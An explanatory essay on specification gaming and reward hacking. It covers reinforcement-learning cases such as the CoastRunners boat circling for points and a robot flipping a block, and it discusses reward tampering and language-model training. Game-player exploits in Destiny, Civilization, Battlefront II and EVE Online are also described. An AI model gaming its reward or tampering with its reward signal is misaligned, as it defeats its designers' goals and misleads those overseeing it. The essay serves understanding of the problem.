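# Maximising the score against the spirit of the game: players, recommender systems and optimised AI

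## The score and the spirit of the game

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what the person who set it wanted. The term belongs to artificial intelligence research, but the behaviour is much older. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the examples of King Midas, whose food turned to gold after he asked that everything he touched do so, and of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the mark. Computer programs that learn by trial and error also do this, and the best-known case involves a boat race.

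OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program the company trained to play the racing game CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark (a standard set of tests) of how well learning programs play racing games.

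The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. Although the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way on the track, circling earned more points than anyone can get by completing the course normally. On average, the program scored 20 percent higher than human players.

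The same points had apparently worked well enough for those human players. People who play a boat-racing game already know what a race is, and they pick up targets on the way to the finish. That knowledge is part of the spirit of the game, the shared understanding, beyond the written rules, of how to play it properly. The 20 percent gap suggests that people were not maximising their scores, though OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether they missed the lagoon or noticed it and preferred to race. The program had no such knowledge of racing. Two of OpenAI's proposed remedies would in effect supply it. The program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course, or be trained on many similar games until it can infer a "common sense" reward under which finishing matters.

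### Score, reward and goal

A score is the number that a game or platform counts, whoever is trying to raise it. A reward is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. In CoastRunners the two were the same, because OpenAI used the game's score as the reward. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes the platform on which the company had begun to run such experiments, and shows how casually a score could be made the reward. A program on Universe saw the pixels of a screen and worked a virtual keyboard and mouse. Flash games, which are small games that run in a web browser, stored their data in too many different ways for the researchers to look up whether the player was succeeding. Many of these games showed a score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network to read the digits from the picture and sent the result to the program as its reward.

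Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper behind a widely used toolkit for such experiments, describes a basic loop in which the program being trained, called the agent, acts on its environment and receives an observation and a reward at each step. The learning algorithm tries to maximise some measure of the total reward. In the standard procedure, as OpenAI put it, agents start from scratch and "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials, repeating whatever happened to earn reward.

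Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For the boat, a policy determines which key to press given what is on the screen. Racing to the finish and circling in the lagoon are two different policies. Researchers compare policies by their value, the total reward a policy earns on average, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. Nothing else about a policy enters the comparison, so fire and collisions count against a policy only if they lose points.

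The intended goal is what the designer or user wanted the score or reward to bring about, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Researchers often use proxies because the goal itself gives the agent too little to learn from, though for a single boat race perhaps OpenAI should simply have rewarded finishing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about learning systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must go to the bottom of the dungeon, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would get no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the in-game score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021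 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Reward hacking is an older name for much the same problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it for cases where a clever, easy solution formally maximises an objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own vision.

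In *Gaming the System*, the computer scientist Robin Hill describes a system whose rules, R, pick out a set M of things that pass. The designers had a vaguer set in mind, G, of the things they actually wanted. To game the system is to construct an X that belongs to M but not to G. In the boat example, M is the set of high-scoring runs, G is the set of well-raced ones, and the lagoon run is in M but not in G. Hill hypothesises that such an X always exists, however much the designers refine the rules.

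A stricter definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions, a proxy and the true one, and write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its value under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In CoastRunners, π is racing and π′ is circling. Hackability depends on the two rewards and the available policies, not on whether any learner ever finds π′. CoastRunners was therefore hackable as soon as someone put three reappearing targets in a lagoon, although the hack only happened later, when an algorithm searched enough to find them.

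Papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also equates them, but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes them by when the behaviour occurs. Reward hacking is behaviour a model learns by exploiting a faulty reward in training, while specification gaming at deployment is the exploitation of a faulty task description. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work, whatever the cause, and its auditors record ambiguous specification gaming separately.

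The division by training seems the most useful of these, but specification gaming is best kept as the general term, since it can cover a person, a company or a machine. Reward hacking is then specification gaming that a system learns because its training rewards it. The boat did both, while a human player who parked in the lagoon for the points would be gaming the specification but would not necessarily have learned the habit through a training process.

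### Neighbouring failures

An exploit is a strategy that earns the score without achieving the intended goal, so playing badly does not count as one. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a running list of cases that Krakovna maintains, includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". When OpenAI had people play a speeded-up version of the table-tennis game Pong, the ball was too fast for them, and they achieved neither the goal nor a good score, getting −11 on a scale from −21 to 21.

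Cheating, in the sense of breaking a rule, is also different from gaming. Hill gives the example of buying a cocktail, which depends on being old enough and having the money. She argues that such plain criteria leave no room for gaming, only for direct violations, such as a purchase by someone under age. The boat broke no rule, since CoastRunners does not forbid going round in circles. The distinction is not always clear, though. Most schools forbid copying homework, but Krakovna and colleagues still count it as specification gaming, presumably because they take the specification to be the mark and not the school's rulebook. This difficulty rarely arises for an agent in a simple game, because the program enforces all the rules and so anything the agent can do is allowed.

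Another way to raise a score is to tamper with the counter. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by performing the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use this to set its score directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and distinguishes tampering from gaming. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the counter worked as designed.

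Not everyone draws the boundary there. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats reward gaming and reward tampering as two branches of reward hacking, and Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise". They point out that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, provided that the effects show up in the state of the world that the function evaluates. Tampering would then be like any other behaviour that the reward may or may not cover. This is correct, but there is still a practical reason to keep the two apart. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), which uses another name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal, explains that a better reward can fix ordinary reward hacking, but that preventing tampering requires a system in which the agent cannot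 get at the reward signal.

Goal misgeneralisation is the easiest of these to confuse with reward hacking, because both look like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct, but the system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Suppose that OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for crossing the finishing line, and that every training course happened to have a red buoy beside the line. On a new course, with the buoy somewhere else, the boat might race expertly to the buoy. Correcting the reward would not have helped, because the problem was that the training courses were too similar. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues classed reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives. They listed separately the cases where the objective is right but the training data are inadequate, such as when a robot brings habits that were safe in an office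 to a factory floor.

### Good and bad surprises

Not every strategy that surprises a system's designers is an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from exploits, such as one involving a Lego brick, to legitimate solutions, such as a famous move in the board game Go.

In the Lego experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. That face is high when the red block sits on the blue one, but also when the red block lies upside down on the table. Flipping a block is much easier than picking it up and placing it, so the arm flipped it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, to rule this out, the reward would also have to require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line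 up with the top of the blue block. People asked to stack two bricks take both conditions for granted, which is probably why the researchers didn't think to specify them.

Move 37 is at the other end. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played it in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The move was a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some of those watching thought the operator had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea has since become part of how people play Go.

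AlphaGo and the block-stacking system are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. Both used reinforcement learning and did well on the measure their designers supplied. Asking an expert whether the behaviour looks sensible does not help, because Move 37 fails that test. They differ in how the measure relates to the goal. AlphaGo's measure was winning, which was also what everyone wanted from it, so any legal route to a win was welcome, however peculiar. In the stacking task, the height of a block's face was only a proxy for the goal of a stacked block.

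Whether the same behaviour counts as a success can also depend on the researchers' goal. Krakovna and colleagues concede that when researchers use games only to test whether an algorithm can raise a score, a loophole is as good as any other solution, and finding one is even a good sign. The lagoon loophole would be a success by that standard, but it was a failure for OpenAI, which wanted to measure racing. Krakovna and colleagues accept that there is therefore no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

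That relies heavily on the intended goal, which tends to be the least well-defined part of the arrangement. OpenAI could describe the goal of CoastRunners only as what "most humans" understand it to be. Designers often discover that they cared about a condition when they see something violate it, and then, as Hill observes, they usually refine the rules to exclude that case. This does little harm with a boat or a brick, because everyone who sees the video immediately agrees on whether the system met the goal.

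Agreement is harder to reach outside games. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that collects "likes" while its task is to serve useful content, and they note that they are assuming this is the platform's goal. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) returned to the boat almost ten years after he had helped to make it famous. He wrote that there is no difference between it and a language model, a system that produces text, whose training reward merely correlates with being helpful in a conversation. He did not argue for this comparison at length, but the parts of the two cases do correspond. In the table, a recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees.

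| Who or what raises the score | The score | Who set it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person playing CoastRunners | Points for hitting targets | The game's designers | Racing well |
| An agent learning NetHack | The in-game score, used as reward | The game's designers; researchers then chose it as the reward | Bringing the amulet back to the surface |
| A recommender system on a social media platform | "Likes" | The company that runs the platform | Content that is useful to the person who sees it |
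| A language model in training | A reward that correlates with seeming helpful | The company that trains the model | Being helpful |

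## How players of online games exploit a scoring rule

Most people who played CoastRunners raced to the finish, and they probably gained little from a high score. But in online games with lasting characters, players keep their money and equipment from one session to the next, and they swap methods on forums and video sites. Exploits in these games tend to follow the same course. A rule rewards some action, thousands of players try variations on it, and somebody finds one that earns an unusually large reward for the effort. Others copy it. The method draws people away from the rest of the game, or spoils the game for those who don't use it, until the designer changes the rule and players start looking for another exploit.

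### Destiny's loot cave

Bungie released Destiny, an online shooter, on 9 September 2014. Once a character reached level 20, it could grow stronger only through better equipment, which players call loot. Killed enemies dropped loot at random, often as an engram, a coded item that an in-game merchant turned into a weapon or armour. Within about two weeks, crowds of high-level players were standing on the hills of the Skywatch region and firing into a cave at very weak enemies.

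In *The Loot Cave* (gangles.ca, 2014), Matthew Gallant explains how the cave worked. An enemy that died there reappeared six seconds later unless a player stood nearby. The game checked only the player's distance, not line of sight, so players on the hills opposite could shoot into the cave with long-range rifles and enemies would keep reappearing. The enemies ran straight for a combat zone on a nearby hilltop and ignored gunfire on the way. Any enemy, however weak, could drop a legendary item, one of the better grades of loot. Gallant singled out this rule as an unusual decision.

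Players call repeating an easy action to collect its reward "farming", and farming the cave took teamwork. An enemy that escaped stayed alive elsewhere and didn't reappear, which reduced the flow of enemies. One player could hardly keep up alone. PopMatters' *Exploring Destiny's Loot Cave* describes how its writer and a stranger took turns firing rockets, and how one of the group chased any enemy that escaped, without anyone speaking.

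Bungie had foreseen the cave, although Gallant thought this dependence on silent cooperation had kept it from doing so. John Hopson, who worked on the company's user research, told the 2015 Game Developers Conference that Bungie knew about the cave before launch and had removed others like it. According to Kotaku's report of the talk, the company left this one alone because farmers got less loot per hour than they would have got by playing normally. Hopson said that they "weren't doing the maths that way".

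Many players didn't believe Hopson. Readers replied under the report that the cave supplied enemies without a break, while a normal mission includes travelling and loading screens, so the cave would yield loot faster even if the chance per enemy were the same. One described a friend who had gained nothing in a week at level 20 and then nearly completed a set of top equipment in a day. GameSpot's *Destiny's Treasure Cave Shut Down by Bungie* also called the cave the most efficient way to earn loot. Kotaku reported Hopson's conclusion without the drop rates behind it, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Anecdotes about random rewards are weak evidence too, because lucky players are more likely to share them.

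Hopson also thought people used the cave mostly because it took little effort, an explanation that holds whoever is right about the rate. A player who weighs loot against attention and risk may reasonably prefer the cave even at a somewhat lower hourly rate. Psychology of Games' *The Psychology of Destiny's Loot Systems* (2014) describes the practice as an attempt to "brute force the random number generator", which is attractive when each attempt takes almost no effort.

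Players also quarrelled over the cave. Hopson said players reported one another for cheating more in those weeks than at any other time. Some players disliked the farmers enough to stop the enemies from reappearing, and the farmers then reported them.

On 25 September, Bungie announced in its *1.0.1.5 Patch Notes + Dev Notes* that it had raised the delay in Skywatch from 6 seconds to 40. It set the same delay for monster caves in four other areas, where it had been 10 or 20 seconds. A spot in Skywatch that could supply at most ten targets a minute could now supply at most one and a half. Bungie called the social experience of a cave run "amazing", but said that shooting at a black hole for hours "isn't our dream for how Destiny is played". It also promised to move the reward, by later increasing the engrams that players got for completing activities. Adam Rosenberg, writing for Digital Trends,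 complained that Bungie had told players to wait and see while taking away their favourite toy.

A day after the patch, Game Informer's *Reader Discussion* (2014) reported that players had already found a new place to farm engrams.

### Optimising the fun out of a game

Soren Johnson, a designer on the strategy series Civilization, had described this pattern three years earlier in Game Developer's *GD Column 17* (2011). "Given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game," he wrote. His team used to say "water finds a crack", meaning that players will find any hole in a design and use it repeatedly. He thought designers rarely know where the holes are until thousands of people are playing and sharing what they find. Players can't unlearn an exploit, even if they were happier before they knew about it.

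Slides on the website of Raph Koster, also a game designer, give a reason why this should reduce players' enjoyment. Koster holds that the fun of a game lies in learning its patterns. Players who want to advance look for the optimal path and take it instead of what he calls the "intended gameplay". Because the optimal path is also the most predictable, players soon have nothing left to learn and the game becomes boring.

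Civilization is mainly a single-player game, so most of Johnson's examples show players making the game worse for themselves. In Civilization III, chopping down a forest gives the nearest city 10 hammers, the game's unit of production. After a certain discovery, workers can also replant forests. To do as well as possible, a player should therefore keep workers planting and felling trees on every tile of the empire indefinitely, which provides an endless supply of hammers but is tedious.

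His second example turns on a small piece of arithmetic. Each citizen of a city works one tile of land, and the city works its own tile for free. A city of size n therefore works n + 1 tiles, which comes to

(n + 1)/n = 1 + 1/n tiles per citizen.

Fifty cities of size 2 and five cities of size 20 both contain 100 citizens, but the small cities work 150 tiles and the large ones only 105. Players called the strategy of building many small cities "infinite city sleaze". It made the hardest difficulty levels trivially easy, but players had to look after a hundred cities. Johnson says that the players who did this knew they were breaking the game and often couldn't stop.

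The fix in Civilization IV was a maintenance cost for each city that rose with the total number of cities. In a simplified version, suppose that a city's free tile is worth b and that each of N cities costs cN to maintain. The net gain from N cities is then bN − cN², which rises until N = b/(2c) and falls after that. Players could still found cities, but founding too many too early would cripple the economy. Johnson wanted to restore decisions that were right in some circumstances and wrong in others, because players have no real choice if one strategy is always best.

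In his third group of cases, players spend their own time to get safe rewards. The role-playing game Morrowind improved a character's skills through repetition, so people spent hours running into walls to raise their Athletics. Before Civilization IV, the Civilization games discarded surplus research. If a technology needed 100 units and a civilisation produced 21 a turn, it had 105 after five turns and lost the extra 5. Careful players adjusted their taxes to avoid this, and visited every city every turn to avoid wasting food and hammers (units of production). Civilization IV solved the problem simply, without taking anything from players, by carrying the surplus over to the next item.

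Johnson would keep some exploits. He asks whether an exploit displaces all other styles of play or is a fun alternative to them, and whether it creates an endless grind or gives a quick shortcut to players who need a little help. In Super Mario Bros., a player can collect one free life after another by bouncing a turtle shell against a staircase. Johnson considers this a good exploit because the developers included it on purpose and it takes some dexterity.

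He also describes a fix that annoyed some players of Civilization III. They had been able to reload a saved game after losing a battle and fight it again until they won. The developers began saving the game's random seed, the number from which it generates chance events, so a refought battle always ended the same way. Some players were glad the temptation was gone, but others missed the trick, and a few accused the game of cheating. The team eventually made this kind of reloading an option that players could choose at the start. That works in a single-player game, but an online game can't easily let each player choose whether a payout can be exploited, because the choice affects everyone else.

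### Idle soldiers and exploding freighters

Star Wars Battlefront II, which Electronic Arts published in November 2017, gave players credits for matches that unlocked characters and crates of equipment. Players earned most of these credits just for being in the match. Those who did exceptionally well earned slightly more, but Madan (2017), in *Gamers are using rubber bands on controllers to grind Star Wars Battlefront*, called the difference trivial. The game removed people who stopped moving, so players stretched rubber bands round the thumbsticks of their controllers to keep their characters turning in circles while they did something else.

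The Heroes vs Villains mode suited idle players particularly well, and they overran it. GameRevolution explained in *Star Wars Battlefront 2's Heroes vs Villains Mode is Being Ruined* that the mode picked a character for anyone who took too long to choose, so an absent player didn't get stuck on the selection screen and lose his place. The game's studio, DICE, had anticipated one form of farming. Ashworth (2017), in *Star Wars Battlefront II Arcade Mode Credits Cap*, reported that the studio had limited the credits from offline play to 500 a day to "stop potential abuse". One player worked out that at this rate a single crate would take him eight days. The cap may have made things worse by moving idle players from offline play, where they bothered nobody, to online matches, where they took up places on teams.

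The EVE Online case, from 2012, took far more skill. EVE is a game of trade and war in space, and its developer, CCP, had just begun to reward players in one of its wars for destroying enemy ships. Players earned loyalty points, a second currency they could spend in special stores, based on the value of what they destroyed. In *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), one of the players responsible tells how his group read the formula before its release and saw that nothing prevented them from destroying their own goods. They put characters on both sides of the war, filled a ship with valuable cargo and shot it down.

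CCP's formula awarded roughly one point for every 10,000 ISK (the main currency) of official value. One of the group's early cargoes was a component that the store sold for 25 points and 25,000 ISK. CCP valued it at 317,000 ISK, so destroying it should have earned about 32 points. Because of a bug, players also earned points for cargo that survived the explosion, and since they could collect that cargo and blow it up again, they got 63.5 points. CCP soon fixed the bug, which halved the reward. The players then gained only about 7 points per component, after subtracting the 25 they had spent, and still paid 25,000 ISK for it. Each point gained therefore cost them about 3,700 ISK, while the group was selling points for about 2,000 ISK each.

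The first patch made the scheme unprofitable, but it also gave the players a reason to find out how CCP set its values. They guessed that each value was a three-month average of market prices. To test this, they picked an item that hardly anyone traded, sold it to one another at absurdly high prices and saw its official value rise sharply. They then did the same with an unwanted item from the loyalty store. By Aryth's account, each point now cost them 81 ISK, about a twenty-fifth of what it had sold for before. They sold store goods until prices collapsed and gave spare points to one side in the war, whose other members thought they were winning through their own efforts.

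CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) confirms that five players used the scheme for about two weeks and then reported it. CCP cancelled their profits, returned the money they had put in and left their accounts in good standing. The size of the profit is uncertain. PC Gamer's *EVE players make over 175,000 blowing up their own spaceships* gave a figure in dollars, but CCP told Prima Games that it hadn't verified the reported total of 5 trillion ISK.

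The three cases don't fit the cycle equally well. Farmers talked openly about the loot cave and the rubber bands, but the EVE group had good reason to keep quiet, since its profits depended on other players buying at the old prices. The EVE scheme also comes close to tampering with the counter, because Aryth's group first changed the number the game used to calculate the group's reward, whereas the cave farmers left the rate of reward unchanged.

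### A payoff table for farming

Players who care about a game farm even when farming makes it worse. Jonas Heide Smith's *Tragedies of the ludic commons* explains this with the theory of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. An even contest and a pleasant place to play are collective goods. All players benefit from them whether or not they help to maintain them, so each player is tempted to leave the work to others.

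In this illustrative example, two players, A and B, meet in the same online mode for a week. If both play properly, the week is worth 4 to each. Each player who farms gains extra rewards worth 3 but makes the mode worse, which lowers the week's value by 2 for both A and B.

| | B plays | B farms |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 5 |
| **A farms** | A gets 5, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

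A scores higher by farming, whether B plays (5 rather than 4) or farms (3 rather than 2). The same is true for B, so both farm and get 3, although both would have got 4 by playing. If either stopped farming alone, that player would get only 2.

More generally, let g be the farmer's gain and c the cost that each farmer imposes on everyone, himself included. Farming pays for the individual whenever g is greater than c. With n players, universal farming leaves everyone worse off whenever g is less than nc. The dilemma exists between these limits,

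c < g < nc,

and the range widens as the number of players grows. In a group of eight with c = 2, everybody would be worse off unless the gain from farming was at least 16.

Smith has some evidence that players see themselves in this position. In 1997 the magazine Games Domain surveyed 594 players of Diablo, an early online hit that suffered badly from cheating. 35 percent of them admitted to cheating, and 89 percent of the cheaters said they would have preferred not to be able to. Smith calls the survey "somewhat informal", and it's easy to disapprove of cheating in a questionnaire. Still, the result is what one would expect from people in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

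Rubber-band farming fits the table well, because an idle player takes a place that his team needs. Surplus research in Civilization also fits when people play against one another, because, as Johnson notes, anyone who doesn't micro-manage will always fall behind. The loot cave fits less well. A second shooter there helped the first, and players who never went lost little directly, though they may have had fewer companions for other missions and met better-armed opponents in the competitive modes. Smith allows for this kind of case, saying that when everybody does the forbidden thing, the result is sometimes just a different game that is still even.

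Smith's example of a solution is PunkBuster, a program that scans a player's computer for signs of cheating. Each player would most like to avoid the scan while his opponent submits to it. PunkBuster prevents this by letting scanned players play only with each other, so either both players are scanned or neither is. Players also create their own remedies by gossiping about offenders and forming clans, which are standing teams that vouch for their members and can expel them. These remedies work best where people expect to meet again.

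These measures are little help against a player who uses a rubber band to keep his character moving. Battlefront II used movement as its sign that a person was present. His copy of the game is unmodified, so a scan finds nothing. Smith points out that designers can block an action outright only if a program can recognise it, which is easy for attacks on other players but hard for offensive language. Half-hearted play is probably even harder to recognise.

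### What a patch can change

In his talk *Cursed Problems in Game Design* (2019), Alex Jaffe, a designer at Riot Games, argues that designers can't count on boredom to stop unwanted behaviour, because "players will rarely optimize for their own enjoyment". He sorts the available repairs into four kinds. Designers can remove the unwanted action, make it harder to carry out, reward something else, or accept the behaviour and make it fun. He calls the last kind "s'mores", after the toasted marshmallow snack, because if players insist on walking into the fire, the designer can at least give them marshmallows to toast.

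Each repair has a drawback for the designer, as the loot cave shows. Bungie could have stopped enemies from reappearing within sight of a player, which would have prevented the exploit but might have left little to shoot at in open country. Longer delays before enemies reappear anywhere carry a similar risk, and Gallant warned that repeated fixes of this sort might empty the areas meant for beginners. Stopping weak enemies from dropping legendary items would have made much of the game's world pointless for anyone past level 20. Gallant favoured giving proper rewards for the difficult missions instead, which Bungie had already promised to do. Five days after the patch, a player called DarthSmurfX (2014) proposed the marshmallow solution in *Public Event Incoming*. He wrote that videos of new caves were already appearing, so Bungie should rework the old one as an official event.

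In December 2017, Electronic Arts also raised the credits every player received at the end of a round, with the largest increase for the best players on each team, and tripled the daily limit on offline credits to 1,500, as PC Gamer's *Star Wars Battlefront 2 patch increases credit and crafting rewards* reported. MCV's *EA ups Star Wars Battlefront 2's post-game rewards* suggested that this might go some way towards discouraging idlers. Any deterrent effect would have to come from the extra credits for the best players, because idlers received the general increase too, and only the extra credits widened the gap between the reward for playing and the reward for being present.

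Some exploits can't be fixed by adjusting a number. Jaffe's example is the auction house in Diablo III, an online game about killing monsters for treasure. Players had long wanted to trade what they found, so the developers built an efficient market where anyone could buy or sell anything. A rare sword was then worth exactly its market price, and the quickest way to get one was to buy it. Jaffe thinks no adjustment could have preserved both the thrill of finding things and the freedom to buy them. The developers eventually removed the auction house.

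### Who decides what the spirit is

Bungie justified its patch by appealing to its own "dream" for the game. Many players thought the dream was none of their concern, and their complaint reflects an old philosophical dispute.

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole more quickly by carrying it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for play. It gives critics of farming a good argument that overcoming the difficulty of getting loot is the game, and that a player who only wants the difficulty out of the way is collecting loot rather than playing.

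However, Suits's theory gives less reason to condemn these players than this suggests. The lusory attitude is an attitude to rules, and a player may be as efficient as she likes within them. The cave farmers broke no rules. Criticism based on his theory applies better to the man with the rubber band. Suits called people who follow a game's rules without trying to achieve its goal "triflers", and a man who watches television while his soldier walks in circles is clearly one.

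Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that written rules can't settle how to play, because people also need conventions about how to apply them. The rules of basketball, for example, forbid a lot of physical contact that players and referees routinely allow. D'Agostino called these shared, unofficial conventions the ethos of a game. His view explains how strangers who have never spoken to a designer can agree on what is fair. On his view, the spirit of a game lies in how people play it, which anyone can observe, rather than in what the designer had in mind. Smith makes a similar point about the arcade game Pong, whose players all understand that they mustn't push each other.

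An ethos needs time and some agreement. Destiny was two weeks old, and its players were reporting one another. EVE's ethos was much older and notoriously permissive. PC Gamer noted at the time that CCP had a history of siding with creative troublemakers unless they were using an obvious bug, so Aryth's group had some reason to think that a market swindle was allowed. CCP replied that the edge of acceptable play "is REALLY hard to see at times but it DOES exist". Smith says a rule against exploits requires "two-way mind-reading", because players have to guess what the designers intended, and the administrators then have to guess whether the players knew.

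David Sirlin, a game designer and former tournament player, argues that players should feel free to use any tactic the rules allow. In his book *Playing to Win* he describes a type of player he calls the scrub, who loses at Street Fighter and complains that his opponent's throws were "cheap". The game allows both throws and ways of dealing with them, but the scrub never learns the latter because he thinks nobody should throw. Such private rules differ from person to person and bind nobody else. Sirlin thinks that people find out how deep a game is only by playing it as hard as the rules permit. He does think organisers should ban a tactic if it leaves players with no reason to use any other, provided that they can state the ban exactly and enforce it.

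On this view the farmers were right to use the cave and Bungie was right to close it. A 40-second delay is exact and the game enforces it automatically, whereas a request not to spend too long at the cave would have been vague and relied on players to comply. But Sirlin is writing about contests, where both sides want to win and a stronger opponent makes for a better match. Much of Destiny isn't a contest between players, so it's unclear what a farmer would be winning, or against whom.

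The protesters' case was about enjoyment, and Gizmodo's *Why killing Destiny's Loot Cave is the worst thing Bungie can do* makes it best. It argues that a game provides a structure in which the audience makes its own fun, and that at some point the creator has to let them. Bungie had advertised a world in which strangers would come together unprompted, and the cave was almost the only place where the writer had seen this happen. Groups that formed there went on to play other parts of the game together. Jenna Brown (2014), in *Destiny*, added that players had few other ways to meet people, since the open areas had no voice chat between strangers. A reader commenting on Push Square's *Bungie Rolls a Boulder in Front of Destiny's Loot Cave* (2014) asked how shooting enemies in a cave differed from killing any other enemy. The question is fair, and harder to answer because Bungie itself had praised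 the cave runs.

In a forum thread begun by Riceamike (2014), *Why are things that shorten your play time removed?*, one contributor was sad to see the cave go but understood the decision. They argued that what counts as gaming the system is partly subjective, but that different ways of playing should give roughly the same reward for the effort they take, or the game becomes unbalanced. Both this argument and Hopson's later explanation, that the cave had set players against each other, are better grounds for the patch than the one Bungie gave in September 2014, because neither depends on how Bungie imagined Destiny. A player with no interest in that can still see that other people were trying to play the game.

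## How a learning algorithm finds the exploit

Aryth's group in EVE Online found its exploit by reading a formula before the game began to use it. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no formula to read, so it comes across an exploit by trial and error and learns it the same way it learns any useful skill.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical way for agents to choose actions while learning to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. At first, every action is random. Over the first 50,000 steps, the share of random actions falls to 5 percent, and the rest of the time each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Those estimates come from the agent's own experience, so the actions that happened to earn reward early on affect what it tries later.

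### A race with a loop in it

An invented race, much simpler than CoastRunners, shows how the estimates grow. A boat can circle in a lagoon forever, collecting 3 points every 10 steps. Or it can follow the course for 100 steps, collecting 1 point every 10 steps and a bonus of B points at the finish, where the race ends.

To compare these, the algorithm needs one number for each. The usual choice is the discounted return. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ times its face value. If rₖ is the reward k steps from now, the return is

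G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Samvelyan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A point 10 steps away is then worth 0.904 now, and a point 100 steps away is worth 0.366.

Suppose that the boat, steering at random, happens to complete a lap of the lagoon. Let q be the estimated return from starting a lap, which is 0 at first. A lap brings 3 points after 10 steps and leaves the boat where it started, with the same choice to make again. The algorithm therefore revises its estimate to

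q ← γ¹⁰(3 + q).

After one lap q is 2.7, after two it is 5.2 and after three it is 7.4. (Real algorithms usually move only part of the way to the new figure each time, which is slower but ends in the same place.) As the estimate rises, the boat chooses the lagoon more often, and each visit raises the estimate further. It stops rising when the two sides are equal, at

q = 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 28.4.

Nothing in this arithmetic identifies a lap as a loophole. The calculation would be the same if the boat got 3 points every 10 steps for rescuing a swimmer.

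The finishing bonus doesn't enter any estimate until the boat has finished the course at least once, which may take a very long time if it steers at random. An agent can therefore settle in the lagoon even when finishing would earn a higher return. That is a failure of search, and a better algorithm might correct it. But if the loop earns the higher return, a better algorithm will only find it more reliably. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a reward is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed.

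Which policy earns more depends on the bonus. The targets along the course are worth

γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … + γ¹⁰⁰ = γ¹⁰(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 6.0,

and the bonus is worth γ¹⁰⁰B, or about 0.366B. Finishing beats circling only if 6.0 + 0.366B is greater than 28.4, so B must exceed about 61. The table repeats the calculation for two other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Value of the course targets | Value now of 1 point at the finish | Bonus needed |
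|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.006 | 506 |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 6.0 | 0.37 | 61 |
| 0.999 | 298.4 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 319 |

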